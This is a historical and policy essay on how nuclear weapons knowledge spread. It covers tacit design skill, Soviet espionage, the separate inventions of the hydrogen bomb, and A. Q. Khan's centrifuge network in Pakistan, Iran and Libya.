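"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented." Textbooks and reports would survive a long halt in weapons work, but tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice, would disappear as its holders died. If nobody designed or built a weapon for about two generations, a country that then wanted one would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

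MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence came from interviews with American designers. By the late 1980s designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. One said the programs accounted for 95 percent of what happened at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They adjusted each new program until it reproduced earlier test results, and relied on experience to judge when to trust it.

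By the designers' accounts, a newcomer with the right training in physics needed five years to become a useful designer and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers, and another estimated about seventy. Younger designers took their results to senior ones, who had seen many tests and rejected most of what they were shown.

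Manufacturing depended on judgment too. Parts picked up small scratches, and the factories could not throw them all away. They asked designers at the laboratories to decide which scratches mattered, and Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. According to one account of production that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that a factory could reproduce a weapon.

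All of this concerns advanced weapons, so it is weaker evidence about a first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence about first bombs in programs that had to relearn what others already knew.

Livermore had access to Los Alamos's papers from its founding in 1952, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Its first two bombs, tested in the spring of 1953, both fizzled, and the first did not knock down the tower it stood on. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. However, it had deliberately tried something Los Alamos had not done, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy a proven design.

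The Soviet program is a better case. When Khariton requested 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, KB-11, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not reduced the experimental work much, and that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. He had a reason to stress his staff's work, but the long effort at KB-11 supports his account.

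MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans took to invent it. This is much weaker evidence, because most of that time went into making plutonium.

### First tests and faster computers

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that few first bombs failed, although many would probably have failed if bomb-building depended heavily on skills that each country had to learn for itself. As far as they could tell in 1995, the first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India had all worked. They had heard rumors of an earlier Indian failure, but an informed source told them the rumors were false. The clearest exception came in 2006, when North Korea's first test yielded less than a kiloton.

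This record shows that a new program can acquire enough skill for a basic bomb without help from veterans. The skill may not come quickly, though, because all of these countries had worked for years before they tested, and their designers had time to practice while builders finished the plants.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a newcomer does not have to learn everything from scratch. Its engineers can bring skills from civilian nuclear power or ordinary military work, and can judge from earlier programs how hard each task is likely to be.

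Computers have also taken over work that once needed large teams. At wartime Los Alamos, groups of women, many of them married to the scientists, did the implosion calculations on mechanical calculators, each assigned one operation. By the 1960s three physicists could send such calculations to a machine. Computers have since improved enormously, and a country that wanted only a 1945-type bomb could now do far more of the design on a computer than Dobson and Selden did.

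Designers at the established laboratories still do not think that computing power replaces experience. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and gave its laboratories some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Yet the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* reports that senior managers at those laboratories say confidence in the arsenal still ultimately rests on expert judgment. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency says that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit on one bus.

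They are talking about keeping a large arsenal of advanced weapons reliable, which is a much stricter standard than making one bomb explode. But even for a first bomb, Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of design is knowing that the bomb will work. A program with only a computer and a library has no test results to check its calculations against, whereas KB-11 was copying a bomb that had already worked.

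### What this implies for the Soviet bomb

The experiment gives a rough upper limit on how much paper design work spies could save a country that already knew the general idea of implosion. The Livermore physicists took 23 months to reach the design they later submitted. If the American description saved KB-11 all of that time, the spies brought the Soviet test forward by about 18 months, because the design had about five months of slack before the plutonium was ready.

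The maximum saving would be smaller for a team of three working full time, which could do three person-years of work in 12 months. Saving those 12 months would have brought the test forward by only seven months. Either way, the actual saving on this part of the work was smaller, because KB-11 repeated so many of the American calculations.

The experiment left out manufacturing. This matters less in this report than it would in a forecast of when a country could have a bomb, because KB-11 had to learn manufacturing skills even with the spies' papers.

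A more serious problem is that the physicists of 1964 began with knowledge that was still secret in 1945. They could rule out a plutonium gun early from unclassified sources, whereas Moscow had learned from Fuchs that it would not work. They also had two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, much of it released to promote civilian nuclear power. Dobson says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) that such information greatly reduced the preliminary experiments a designer would need. Without spies, Soviet physicists would have had to do those experiments themselves.

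Khariton and Zeldovich had been calculating chain reactions since 1939, while Dobson and Selden had to learn the subject from the beginning. KB-11 also had hundreds of full-time staff who could talk to one another and try things out, so it would probably have done the calculations faster than the Livermore physicists did. It is much less certain how soon KB-11 would have learned that the plutonium gun would not work and settled on implosion. A delay in that decision could have pushed the total saving above 18 months.

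## Hydrogen bombs, where the missing piece was an idea

By the end of 1945 Soviet physicists had a good description of the American atomic bomb, but they needed more than three years to make the plutonium for a copy. With the hydrogen bomb, designers mainly lacked an idea of how to make one work, sometimes for years. All five states that built one had already tested an atomic bomb, so they had fissile material, plants to make more, weapons laboratories and test sites.

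A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its power from fusion, in which light nuclei join together, rather than from fission. The usual fuels are based on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse only when they are extremely hot. Early designs used an atomic bomb, the obvious source of that heat, but they either failed to ignite the fuel or burned too little of it. All five states ended up with a two-stage bomb, in which an atomic bomb compresses and ignites a separate supply of fusion fuel.

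| State | First atomic test | First two-stage test | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Some of these dates are debatable. Pierre Billaud, who directed the French design laboratory at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, puts the Soviet interval at four years because he counts a single-stage bomb of August 1953. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024) counts a Chinese test of December 1966, which shortens China's interval to 26 months. *Britain's thermonuclear bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that Orange Herald, another device from the British tests of 1957, was very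 probably just a large atomic bomb.

The oddest result is still that China had a hydrogen bomb before France, even though France was richer and had tested its atomic bomb more than four years earlier.

### The American detour

Until 1950 American work centered on a design later called the classical Super. Edward Teller wanted to use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in part of a mass of liquid deuterium, so that it would spread through the rest. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and in March he approved an all-out program. The calculations behind the design were still very incomplete.

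*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) recounts what happened next, using a secret memorandum that Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, and his assistant Cornelius Everett found that igniting the fuel would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Tritium has to be made in reactors, and the reactor time needed for one kilogram could have produced plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it. Bethe concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong."

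Ulam found the solution in January 1951, while he was trying to improve atomic bombs. Teller made his suggestion more practical, and they wrote it up that March. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Mike, which released about ten megatons, the energy of ten million tons of TNT.

Bethe thought the idea had come from a series of accidents, and that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Later programs had an advantage when their own early designs failed, because they knew from the American tests that some other design worked.

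Mike weighed about 80 tons, much of it refrigeration equipment, and no aircraft could have carried it. A practical bomb needed a solid fuel made with lithium-6, which has to be separated from ordinary lithium. Goncharov (1997) recounts in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* that the Americans started building a large plant to produce it only in May 1952 and did not have the minimum they needed until the spring of 1954. Once the United States had the idea, the timing of a usable weapon again depended on industrial production.

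### What Fuchs handed over in 1948

Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, more than four years before Ulam's idea, so he could tell Moscow only about the classical Super. On 13 March 1948 he met a Soviet intelligence officer in London and gave him papers describing it in detail. Goncharov writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the papers included measurements and calculations on how to ignite the fuel. They assumed that the burning would then spread, which Ulam and Fermi later found very doubtful. Soviet theorists worked on their own version, which they called the Tube, until 1954, more than three years after the Americans had lost faith in the original.

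A more promising part of the papers described an igniter for the classical Super that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had invented in the spring of 1946. It used an early form of the two-stage principle. In 1952 Bethe argued that Fuchs's information would have led the Soviets to the same failure as the Americans. Teller replied that the old and new designs were less different than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs had worked on a line of research that proved crucial.

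Both men had political reasons for their views. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that if Bethe was right, Robert Oppenheimer had been sensible not to support Teller's early schemes, whereas if Teller was right, people like Oppenheimer had squandered an American lead.

Bethe seems to have been right about the bomb as a whole and Teller about the igniter. But both countries first had the igniter as part of a bomb design that did not work, and having it on paper did not give them the idea of building a whole bomb on the same principle. Fuchs and von Neumann applied for a patent on the igniter in May 1946, and it took nearly five years before anyone at Los Alamos saw how to build such a bomb. The Soviet Union had the same igniter design from March 1948 and took almost six years.

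The papers had a much quicker effect on Soviet organization. By 20 April a translation had gone to Stalin, Molotov and Beria, who took it as a sign that the Americans were about to make great advances. On 10 June the government ordered KB-11, the weapons laboratory, to study a hydrogen bomb, and gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a group of theorists under Igor Tamm. It also ordered better housing for the participants, including a separate room for Andrei Sakharov, a young member of Tamm's group.

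Tamm's group was supposed to check calculations for the Tube and was not allowed to see the intelligence. Within about four months, Sakharov had thought of a different bomb design. So Fuchs's information may have been most useful because it frightened the government into hiring Sakharov.

Secrecy also wasted some of the information. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see stolen data on how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Officials refused because that would expose the documents to "extra" people, but they agreed to send the numbers without naming the source. Tamm received them on 27 April, but an American journal had already published similar data on 15 April. The figures were many tens of times higher than the group had assumed, and they made Sakharov's design look far better.

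### The layer cake and the turn of 1954

Sakharov's bomb had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and he named it Sloika, after a layered pastry. Teller had thought of a similar design in 1946 and called it the Alarm Clock, but Sakharov did not know about it. The Soviet Union tested the Sloika on 12 August 1953. It released about 400 kilotons, some 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it.

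American experts have usually dismissed the Sloika as an inflated atomic bomb because it had only one stage, got about four fifths of its energy from fission, and could not be made indefinitely more powerful. Wellerstein and Geist think this is unfair. Soviet designers expected to develop the Sloika into a bomb of more than a megaton, and they did not see until mid-1954 how hard it would be to make such a bomb cheaply and still fit it in their aircraft.

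By then they had a better idea, which Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich had proposed in a short memorandum in January 1954. A separate atomic bomb would compress a device that, in their sketch, looks very much like a Sloika. They had not yet settled how to carry the energy from the bomb to the device, but they had a good answer by August. Soviet histories call this Sakharov's Third Idea, although the participants never agreed on whose it was. One of them, Lev Feoktistov, recalled that new ideas came "suddenly like light in a dark kingdom."

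The Soviet Union tested the two-stage bomb, RDS-37, on 22 November 1955. It yielded 1.6 megatons, after the designers had halved its power for the test. It used only about a quarter of the nuclear explosive materials that the planned large Sloika needed. The government had the few large Sloikas taken apart to reuse their uranium and lithium.

### Fallout, yields or independent thought

RDS-37 came only 27 months after the Sloika, and many Western writers have suspected that the Soviets had help. Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the help came from the Mike test. The explosion scattered debris around the world, including heavy elements that form when uranium absorbs many neutrons almost at once. American scientists discovered the elements einsteinium and fermium in the debris. Bethe said in interviews that competent physicists could have inferred from such debris that the fuel had been strongly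 compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business."

Some people had worried about this beforehand. Vannevar Bush, who had reviewed what American scientists learned from the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb, urged the government to postpone the Mike test. Oppenheimer also thought the Soviets would learn a lot from it. Bethe considered the three years between Mike and RDS-37 about right for analyzing the debris and then building a bomb. But he said of the conclusion, "I think this is probably true. I can't prove it." Hirsch and Mathews also say that nobody knows whether the Soviets used the debris.

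De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, doubts that the evidence they describe would have been enough. He thinks an analyst would not arrive at the two-stage idea from signs of very intense neutron exposure alone and would have needed some further clue.

The simplest clue the Soviets could have taken from the American Mike test was the size of the explosion. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, thought the Soviets would very probably have built their bomb much later if the Americans had not tested theirs. Mike was some ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets could hope to get cheaply from a Sloika, so they could have inferred that a better design existed. If they did, they were slow to do so, because a month after Mike, Beria still thought the American device was of the same type as the Sloika. He demanded that the Sloika be finished, in a memorandum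 quoted in an installment of Goncharov's history in Physics Today.

A Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in 1991 to prompt a response from Soviet weapons designers. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov responded in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), after the authorities had lifted some restrictions. Goncharov, who worked on RDS-37 in Sakharov's department, published his history the same year. These men were defending their own laboratory's achievement, so the dated documents are better evidence than their opinions.

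The documents favor independent invention. In January 1949, nearly four years before Mike, Sakharov wrote that an extra plutonium charge might be used to compress a Sloika in advance. Goncharov calls this the basic idea of a two-stage bomb, though Sakharov did not return to it for five years. The designers' summary of RDS-37, written in 1955 when they had no Western critics to answer, dates work on the principle to 1950 and the first success to early 1954.

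Wellerstein and Geist add that even after inventing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were not sure whether the American ones worked the same way. That would be very strange if they had got the idea from American debris. Wellerstein and Geist also point out that the Russian security services would surely have liked to take credit for the bomb away from Sakharov, who became a famous dissident, but have never done so.

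The American tests probably still had some effect. In March 1954, after the January memorandum but before the concept was finished in August, the United States exploded a bomb of about 15 megatons, which must have encouraged Soviet designers to drop the Sloika.

### Britain and the Soviet debris

The evidence that fallout revealed the idea is stronger in Britain's case, though it comes only from Bethe's memory. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Americans gave the British samples of debris from every Soviet test because they wanted a second opinion. He said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

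Britain tested a two-stage device in May 1957, less than 18 months after RDS-37 exploded in November 1955. That does not fit Bethe's belief that the British then needed about three years to build their bomb, like the Soviets after Mike. So short a time is possible, since other countries took about as long once they had the idea. The British may also have already had a rough notion of it, which the debris confirmed.

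British scientists had little else to go on. Their Los Alamos veterans had brought home the same design as Fuchs, the classical Super, and the McMahon Act had cut Britain off from American work before Ulam had his idea.

### Why China was quick

"How the Chinese got it is a puzzle to which I have no solution," Bethe said of the hydrogen bomb in 1989. Part of the answer is that China started early. Zhang, who draws on Chinese memoirs, blogs and other publications, recounts that the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, asked a visiting Soviet expert how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic bomb and got no satisfactory answer. Liu concluded that China would have to work it out alone, that this would take a long time, and that the work could not wait until the atomic bomb was finished. In December 1960 his ministry set up a separate group of theorists. Yu Min joined the next month, and the group grew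 to nearly 40 people. China had been working on the problem for almost four years when it tested its first atomic bomb, and took six years in all to solve it.

In 1963, after finishing their theoretical work on the atomic bomb, some of its designers also began work on the hydrogen bomb under the physicist Peng Huanwu. This second team had some Soviet information, but it was misleading. In 1957 Moscow had promised to send samples that included a layer-cake bomb, or Sloika, but it never did. Peng's team obtained an incomplete description of the design, perhaps from the Soviet engineers who helped to design a plant for its lithium fuel. The team studied it for about a year and decided that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. In 1965 Chinese designers returned to it anyway, along with a scheme of Yu's that was much like the classical Super, but made no progress with either.

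They also got special permission to borrow every foreign newspaper in the Beijing library, including all issues of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, and reportedly carried them off in jeeps. All they found was one sentence about Teller's "brilliant idea" that had led to the hydrogen bomb. At a workshop, another physicist showed magazine photographs of nuclear missiles and argued that the missiles' shape did not suit a layer cake. This was almost purely knowledge of feasibility. The Chinese knew that there was an idea and that it was probably not the layer cake, the Soviet idea they already had.

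The government pressed them to work faster. When Liu told Zhou Enlai in November 1964 that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years, Zhou said five years was too long, and Mao later complained that three was too slow. In January 1965 the ministry merged Yu's theorists with the designers who had just finished the atomic bomb. The combined group still had no workable design by the middle of that year, but it tested one in December 1966.

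### Why France was slow

French designers knew much more than Chinese designers did. They knew which fuel other countries used and had a rough idea of the size, weight and power of the American weapons at NATO bases in Europe. They also had a powerful American computer. But they could not study the fallout from other countries' tests, which Billaud greatly regretted.

Their main problem until 1966 was that the government did not want a hydrogen bomb. The Defense Ministry refused to fund thermonuclear research because it was worried about money and wanted simpler warheads quickly for its bombers, missiles and submarines. In 1963 President de Gaulle endorsed a plan to give the submarines large fission warheads instead.

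De Gaulle changed his mind when he realized that China might have a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he told Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible, that he wanted a test by "1968 at the latest." Few others in the government cared. When Peyrefitte reminded Prime Minister Georges Pompidou that the General could not bear to stop short of a hydrogen bomb, Pompidou replied, "The General, yes, but what about us?"

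De Gaulle's pressure led to threats and dismissals, and Billaud was the first to lose his post. The senior managers who replaced people like him knew little nuclear physics, so they could offer little guidance. Even so, the French had the idea within 15 months of de Gaulle's order. Early in 1967 an engineer noticed an odd effect in some computer calculations, a colleague explained it, and in April Michel Carayol used it to design a two-stage bomb.

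Hardly anyone noticed Carayol's design. He was a quiet man who wrote a very short note and did not even mark it secret. The head of his branch liked the design but continued to work on his own. Billaud admits that he found it too strange and reacted badly, which he greatly regrets. In early September the laboratories agreed to test Carayol's design the next summer, along with two others that would have performed poorly.

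Two weeks later a hint arrived from Britain. Sir William Cook, who had directed British thermonuclear research in the 1950s, had been remarking to the French military attaché in London that France should look for something simpler. On 19 September 1967 the attaché brought a brief technical message to Paris. It contained no drawings or calculations, but a senior official saw at once that it matched Carayol's design. The French abandoned the other two designs and tested Carayol's successfully on 24 August 1968.

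Billaud is almost certain that the British government approved the hint, perhaps to soften de Gaulle's opposition to British entry into the Common Market. He thinks it saved only one or two months, because further calculations would soon have shown which designs were weaker. As one of the bomb's designers, he had reason to play down the British contribution, and he admits that without the hint he would have expected a smaller trial before any megaton test. But Carayol's note clearly came first, and Billaud says that without the note the French would have had trouble understanding Cook's message and might have taken it for a trick.

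### What the idea was worth

After a country's designers had the idea, they needed less than two years to test it:

| State | Designers had the idea | First two-stage test | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | March 1951 | November 1952 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | January 1954 | November 1955 | 22 |
| China | After mid-1965 | December 1966 | At most 18 |
| France | April 1967 | August 1968 | 16 |

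These times are similar for such different countries. A first atomic bomb, by contrast, had taken Britain 69 months from the decision to the test and China 117, mostly to build plants and get them working. Once the plants existed, any delay in finding the idea delayed the hydrogen bomb, so a follower that received the idea early could have saved all the time it would otherwise have spent looking for it.

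Suppose a spy had sent Moscow Ulam and Teller's report in March 1951. At the pace they later managed, the Soviets would have finished a design by early 1953. They certainly had the materials by August 1953, since the Sloika used the same kinds, so they could have tested a two-stage bomb then, about 27 months earlier than they did. That is more than the one to two years that spying probably saved them on the atomic bomb, for which spies delivered thousands of pages.

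The figure is probably a little high. Turning the idea into a bomb takes a lot of computing, and the Soviets did many of the calculations for RDS-37 on an early computer they did not have in 1951. The American calculations were just as important, and National Security Archive (2015) calls one set of them essential to the Mike test. Goncharov thinks Fuchs's igniter was so far ahead of its time because nobody in 1946 could have calculated what it would do.

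China would have saved much less time. If its designers had received the idea on the day of their first atomic test and had then taken 18 months, they would have tested in April 1966, only eight months earlier than they did. They had already done most of their searching while others built the enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

Priority explains the order in which countries developed hydrogen bombs better than computing power does. China assigned dozens of theorists to the problem years before it had an atomic bomb. France had far better computers than China but hardly anyone working on the problem until 1966, and it finished last. Even if Cook had sent his message in 1962, the French Defense Ministry would probably have refused to pay for the bomb.

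## The same centrifuge drawings in Pakistan, Iran and Libya

In December 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left the Netherlands with stolen centrifuge designs. He used them in Pakistan and later sold them to Iran and Libya. Anyone with these drawings still had to build the machines in large numbers and keep them running, whereas the designers of hydrogen bombs already had their plants.

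Pakistan, Iran and Libya all had the same centrifuge drawings, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment. Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb within about ten years. Iran took almost twenty to announce that it had enriched any uranium, and Libya never did.

### Khan and his network

Khan moved to West Germany to study in 1961 and earned a doctorate in Belgium in 1972. According to the Nuclear Museum, he began working that year on enrichment for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop in the centrifuge building at Urenco's supposedly secure Almelo plant, and workers who thought nothing of seeing Khan walk through carrying a notebook.

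A. Q. Khan flew out of Amsterdam with his wife and two daughters just as the Dutch authorities were growing suspicious of him. David Albright's *Peddling Peril* ranks his theft of centrifuge designs as the most dangerous act of nuclear espionage, though there is a good case for ranking Klaus Fuchs's spying first.

Unlike Fuchs, Khan went to work in the program that received his documents. He had spent three years around people who made centrifuges, and in 1976 he founded a laboratory at Kahuta to build them. Pakistan therefore gained some of the tacit knowledge that Soviet designers had to develop for themselves.

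By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the more advanced P-2, which it had adapted from a German design. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this left him with surplus P-1 parts, and he began to export. Iran, Libya and North Korea became customers. Iraq received an offer in 1990 and reportedly turned it down. North Korea paid in ballistic missile technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2004 Khan publicly admitted running the network, and Pakistan put him under house arrest.

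### What each country received

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, wanted a bomb after his country lost a war to India in 1971 and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. He gave Khan a laboratory outside the national atomic energy commission. Khan later said the laboratory first enriched uranium successfully in April 1978, little more than two years after he returned to Pakistan.

Pakistan also had help from China. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study of nuclear assistance, recounts that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. In a letter that the *Washington Post* quoted in 2009, Khan agreed that China had supplied uranium and a weapon design, but wrote that it was Pakistanis who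 had put up a centrifuge plant in China. He may be right, since China had built its own program on gaseous diffusion, though he tended to boast about his work.

Iran bought drawings and sample centrifuges in 1987. The Nuclear Museum mentions an alleged deal that year for 50,000 machines, but Iran received nothing close to that. Dawn, citing the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, reports that the network later sent parts for roughly 500 P-1s. Iran told inspectors that it had not taken the other items on offer, which concerned making weapons.

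Libya bought the most complete package, which The Dispatch (2021) describes as a "turn-key" capability, with weapon designs and equipment for an enrichment plant that Libyans could quickly build and operate. In October 2003 the United States and Britain arranged the seizure of the *BBC China*, a ship carrying more centrifuge equipment to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi renounced the program that December. Inspectors found most of the equipment in boxes and found no enriched uranium.

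| | Pakistan | Iran | Libya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designs arrive | December 1975 | 1987 | 1997 |
| What came with them | Khan himself; later a Chinese weapon design and enriched uranium | Sample machines; later parts for about 500 | Machines, parts, equipment for a whole plant and weapon designs |
| First enrichment | 1978 | Small secret tests from 1999; announced in April 2006 | None |
| Outcome | Enough uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s; tests in 1998 | Large stock just below weapons grade by 2025; no bomb | Gave up in December 2003 |

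Libya bought the most equipment of the three countries but got the least out of it. Iran and Libya also had better information than Pakistan in one respect, because Khan's laboratory had already made the P-1 work. In 1976 nobody at Kahuta could be sure that Pakistani workshops could build a centrifuge.

The comparison is weaker than the table suggests. Libya stopped after six years, and Iran had not enriched any uranium either by 1993, six years after its purchase. Gaddafi had also begun talking to Britain and the United States months before they seized the ship, because he wanted to end his country's isolation. With more time, Libya might have built a working plant, but most of its machines were still in boxes, so it was probably not close.

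Iran's 19 years include about two in which it suspended enrichment under agreements with European governments. Its lack of a bomb is also a poor measure of its technical ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) says that, by American assessments, Iran halted its weapons program in late 2003. Iran was slow to master enrichment, but by March 2022 American officials thought it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in as little as a week.

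Pakistan's test date is even less useful. The country tested in May 1998 because India had tested two weeks earlier, and Kroenig thinks Pakistan had assembled its first weapon by 1990.

### Does help from abroad speed a program?

Kroenig concludes that help makes a country much more likely to get a bomb. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counts assistance as "sensitive" if a capable supplier state helped with weapon design, provided a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped build plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He does not count research reactors or training.

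He then used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will get one in a given year. Sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 percent, for example from 1 percent to about 8 percent.

Industrial capacity had a far larger effect. Kroenig counted a country as having it if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. A country that met both conditions had about 31 times the chance of a similar country that did not.

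These figures are imprecise because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly two to 28 times for the effect of assistance. It is fairly safe to conclude that assistance was associated with success, but "eight times" is only a rough estimate.

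Suppliers may also have picked clients who were already determined to build a bomb. Kroenig dealt with this by looking only at the 18 countries that had weapons programs, where assistance multiplied the chance by about four. He also matched each assisted country with an unassisted one of similar wealth, industry and security, and found a larger effect, of more than 1,200 percent. Matching cannot account for how badly a government wanted a bomb, unless that is reflected in its rivalries and alliances.

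The study is of limited use for judging Khan's drawings because it leaves out their theft. Kroenig lists France and China as Pakistan's suppliers, starting in 1974, but not the Netherlands, because it did not intend to help. By the same rule, the Soviet Union counts as a country without assistance, despite Fuchs's espionage. The results therefore concern partners who sent machinery, material or engineers.

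Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, had been more skeptical of such help. He wrote about the Khan network and its customers in 2005 and argued, in Kroenig's summary, that countries without deep experience of producing weapons material would still struggle because they lacked tacit knowledge. He went further in a later chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, about assistance that impedes nuclear programs. This can happen, as the Chinese found when their Soviet engineers left.

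Kroenig's list partly supports Montgomery. Of its 12 recipients of sensitive assistance, eight still have no bomb. Some of the eight, such as Japan, were not trying to build one, but Iraq and Libya were. North Korea, the fourth recipient to succeed, used plutonium from its own reactor in its first test in 2006, not material from Khan's centrifuges. The two scholars also measure different things. Assistance could improve a country's odds of ever getting a bomb and still leave it with years of trouble, as seems to have happened in Iran.

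Scholars have had a similar argument about civilian nuclear help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. *Supply to Deny*, however, argues that such studies overshadow cases in which suppliers used nuclear trade to discourage weapons. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, examined Tito's Yugoslavia, which received a good deal of foreign cooperation and never built a bomb.

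### Managers and the state

Jacques Hymans attributes the poor record of later nuclear weapons programs mainly to management. In his 2012 article *Botching the Bomb*, he counted seven countries that started dedicated weapons programs before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started after 1970, only three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. The later programs could draw on far more published information, so a lack of information can hardly have slowed them.

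His book of the same year, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, draws on detailed histories of programs including those of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina to argue that scientists do good work when leaders respect their professional judgment. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere instead, which harms the work. They set impossible deadlines, reward loyalty and frighten people out of reporting problems.

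Another possible explanation for the counts is that late starters faced more obstacles, which slowed them down. After 1970 most countries joined a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and suppliers began to control exports. Late starters were also generally poorer. But Pakistan faced these obstacles too and was poorer than either Iran or Libya.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares the Iraqi and Libyan programs, using interviews with scientists and documents from inside both, and attributes their failures to weak state institutions. Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had each weakened those institutions to protect their rule, which left them without the means to plan a large technical project or check its progress. Libya was the more extreme case because Gaddafi had dismantled many of the normal government institutions and the country had few engineers. Although he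 could buy an enrichment plant, he could not easily acquire an organization able to assemble it.

Hymans's account fits Libya better than any theory about the quality of the drawings. It fits Pakistan less well, since Pakistan's institutions were not strong. But Khan had money, priority and a laboratory that few people could interfere with. That independence later made it easy for him to sell centrifuges.

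Iran falls between Pakistan and Libya. It had more industry than Pakistan, but many of its nuclear specialists had left after the 1979 revolution, and it was at war with Iraq when it bought the drawings. Its leaders also seem to have been less impatient for a bomb than Bhutto was, and nobody in Tehran in the 1990s appears to have pushed the program nearly as hard as Beria had pushed the Soviet one.

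### Building centrifuges without Khan

The drawings may also not have been very important, because a determined country could have managed without them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with declassified American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly any state could now make a basic centrifuge of the type developed in the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials.

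Summaries of Kemp's findings differ slightly on how many countries succeeded in getting centrifuges. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 of the 20 as having done so without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 that did so with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp thinks access to technology stopped being a serious constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, when Khan was setting up at Kahuta. He told MIT News that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

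If Kemp is right, the stolen designs saved Pakistan time, but it could have enriched uranium without them. It is hard to say how much time they saved. Steenbeck's group in the Soviet Union took about a decade to reach a pilot plant. Pakistan had highly enriched uranium for a bomb in about the same time, so the designs could well have saved it several years, although it also benefited from decades of general progress in engineering.

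Iran had drawings, samples and parts and still needed 12 years for its first small tests, which is harder to reconcile with Kemp's result. But even when a country is able to build a basic centrifuge, its government may not organize the work well or treat it as urgent, so Kemp's findings are compatible with Hymans's. Together, their findings explain the three cases better than access to the drawings does.

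### Bombing the plants and leaving the knowledge

Soviet and Pakistani engineers had designs before they had factories. By contrast, Iran was left in June 2025 with a generation of experience but badly damaged plants.

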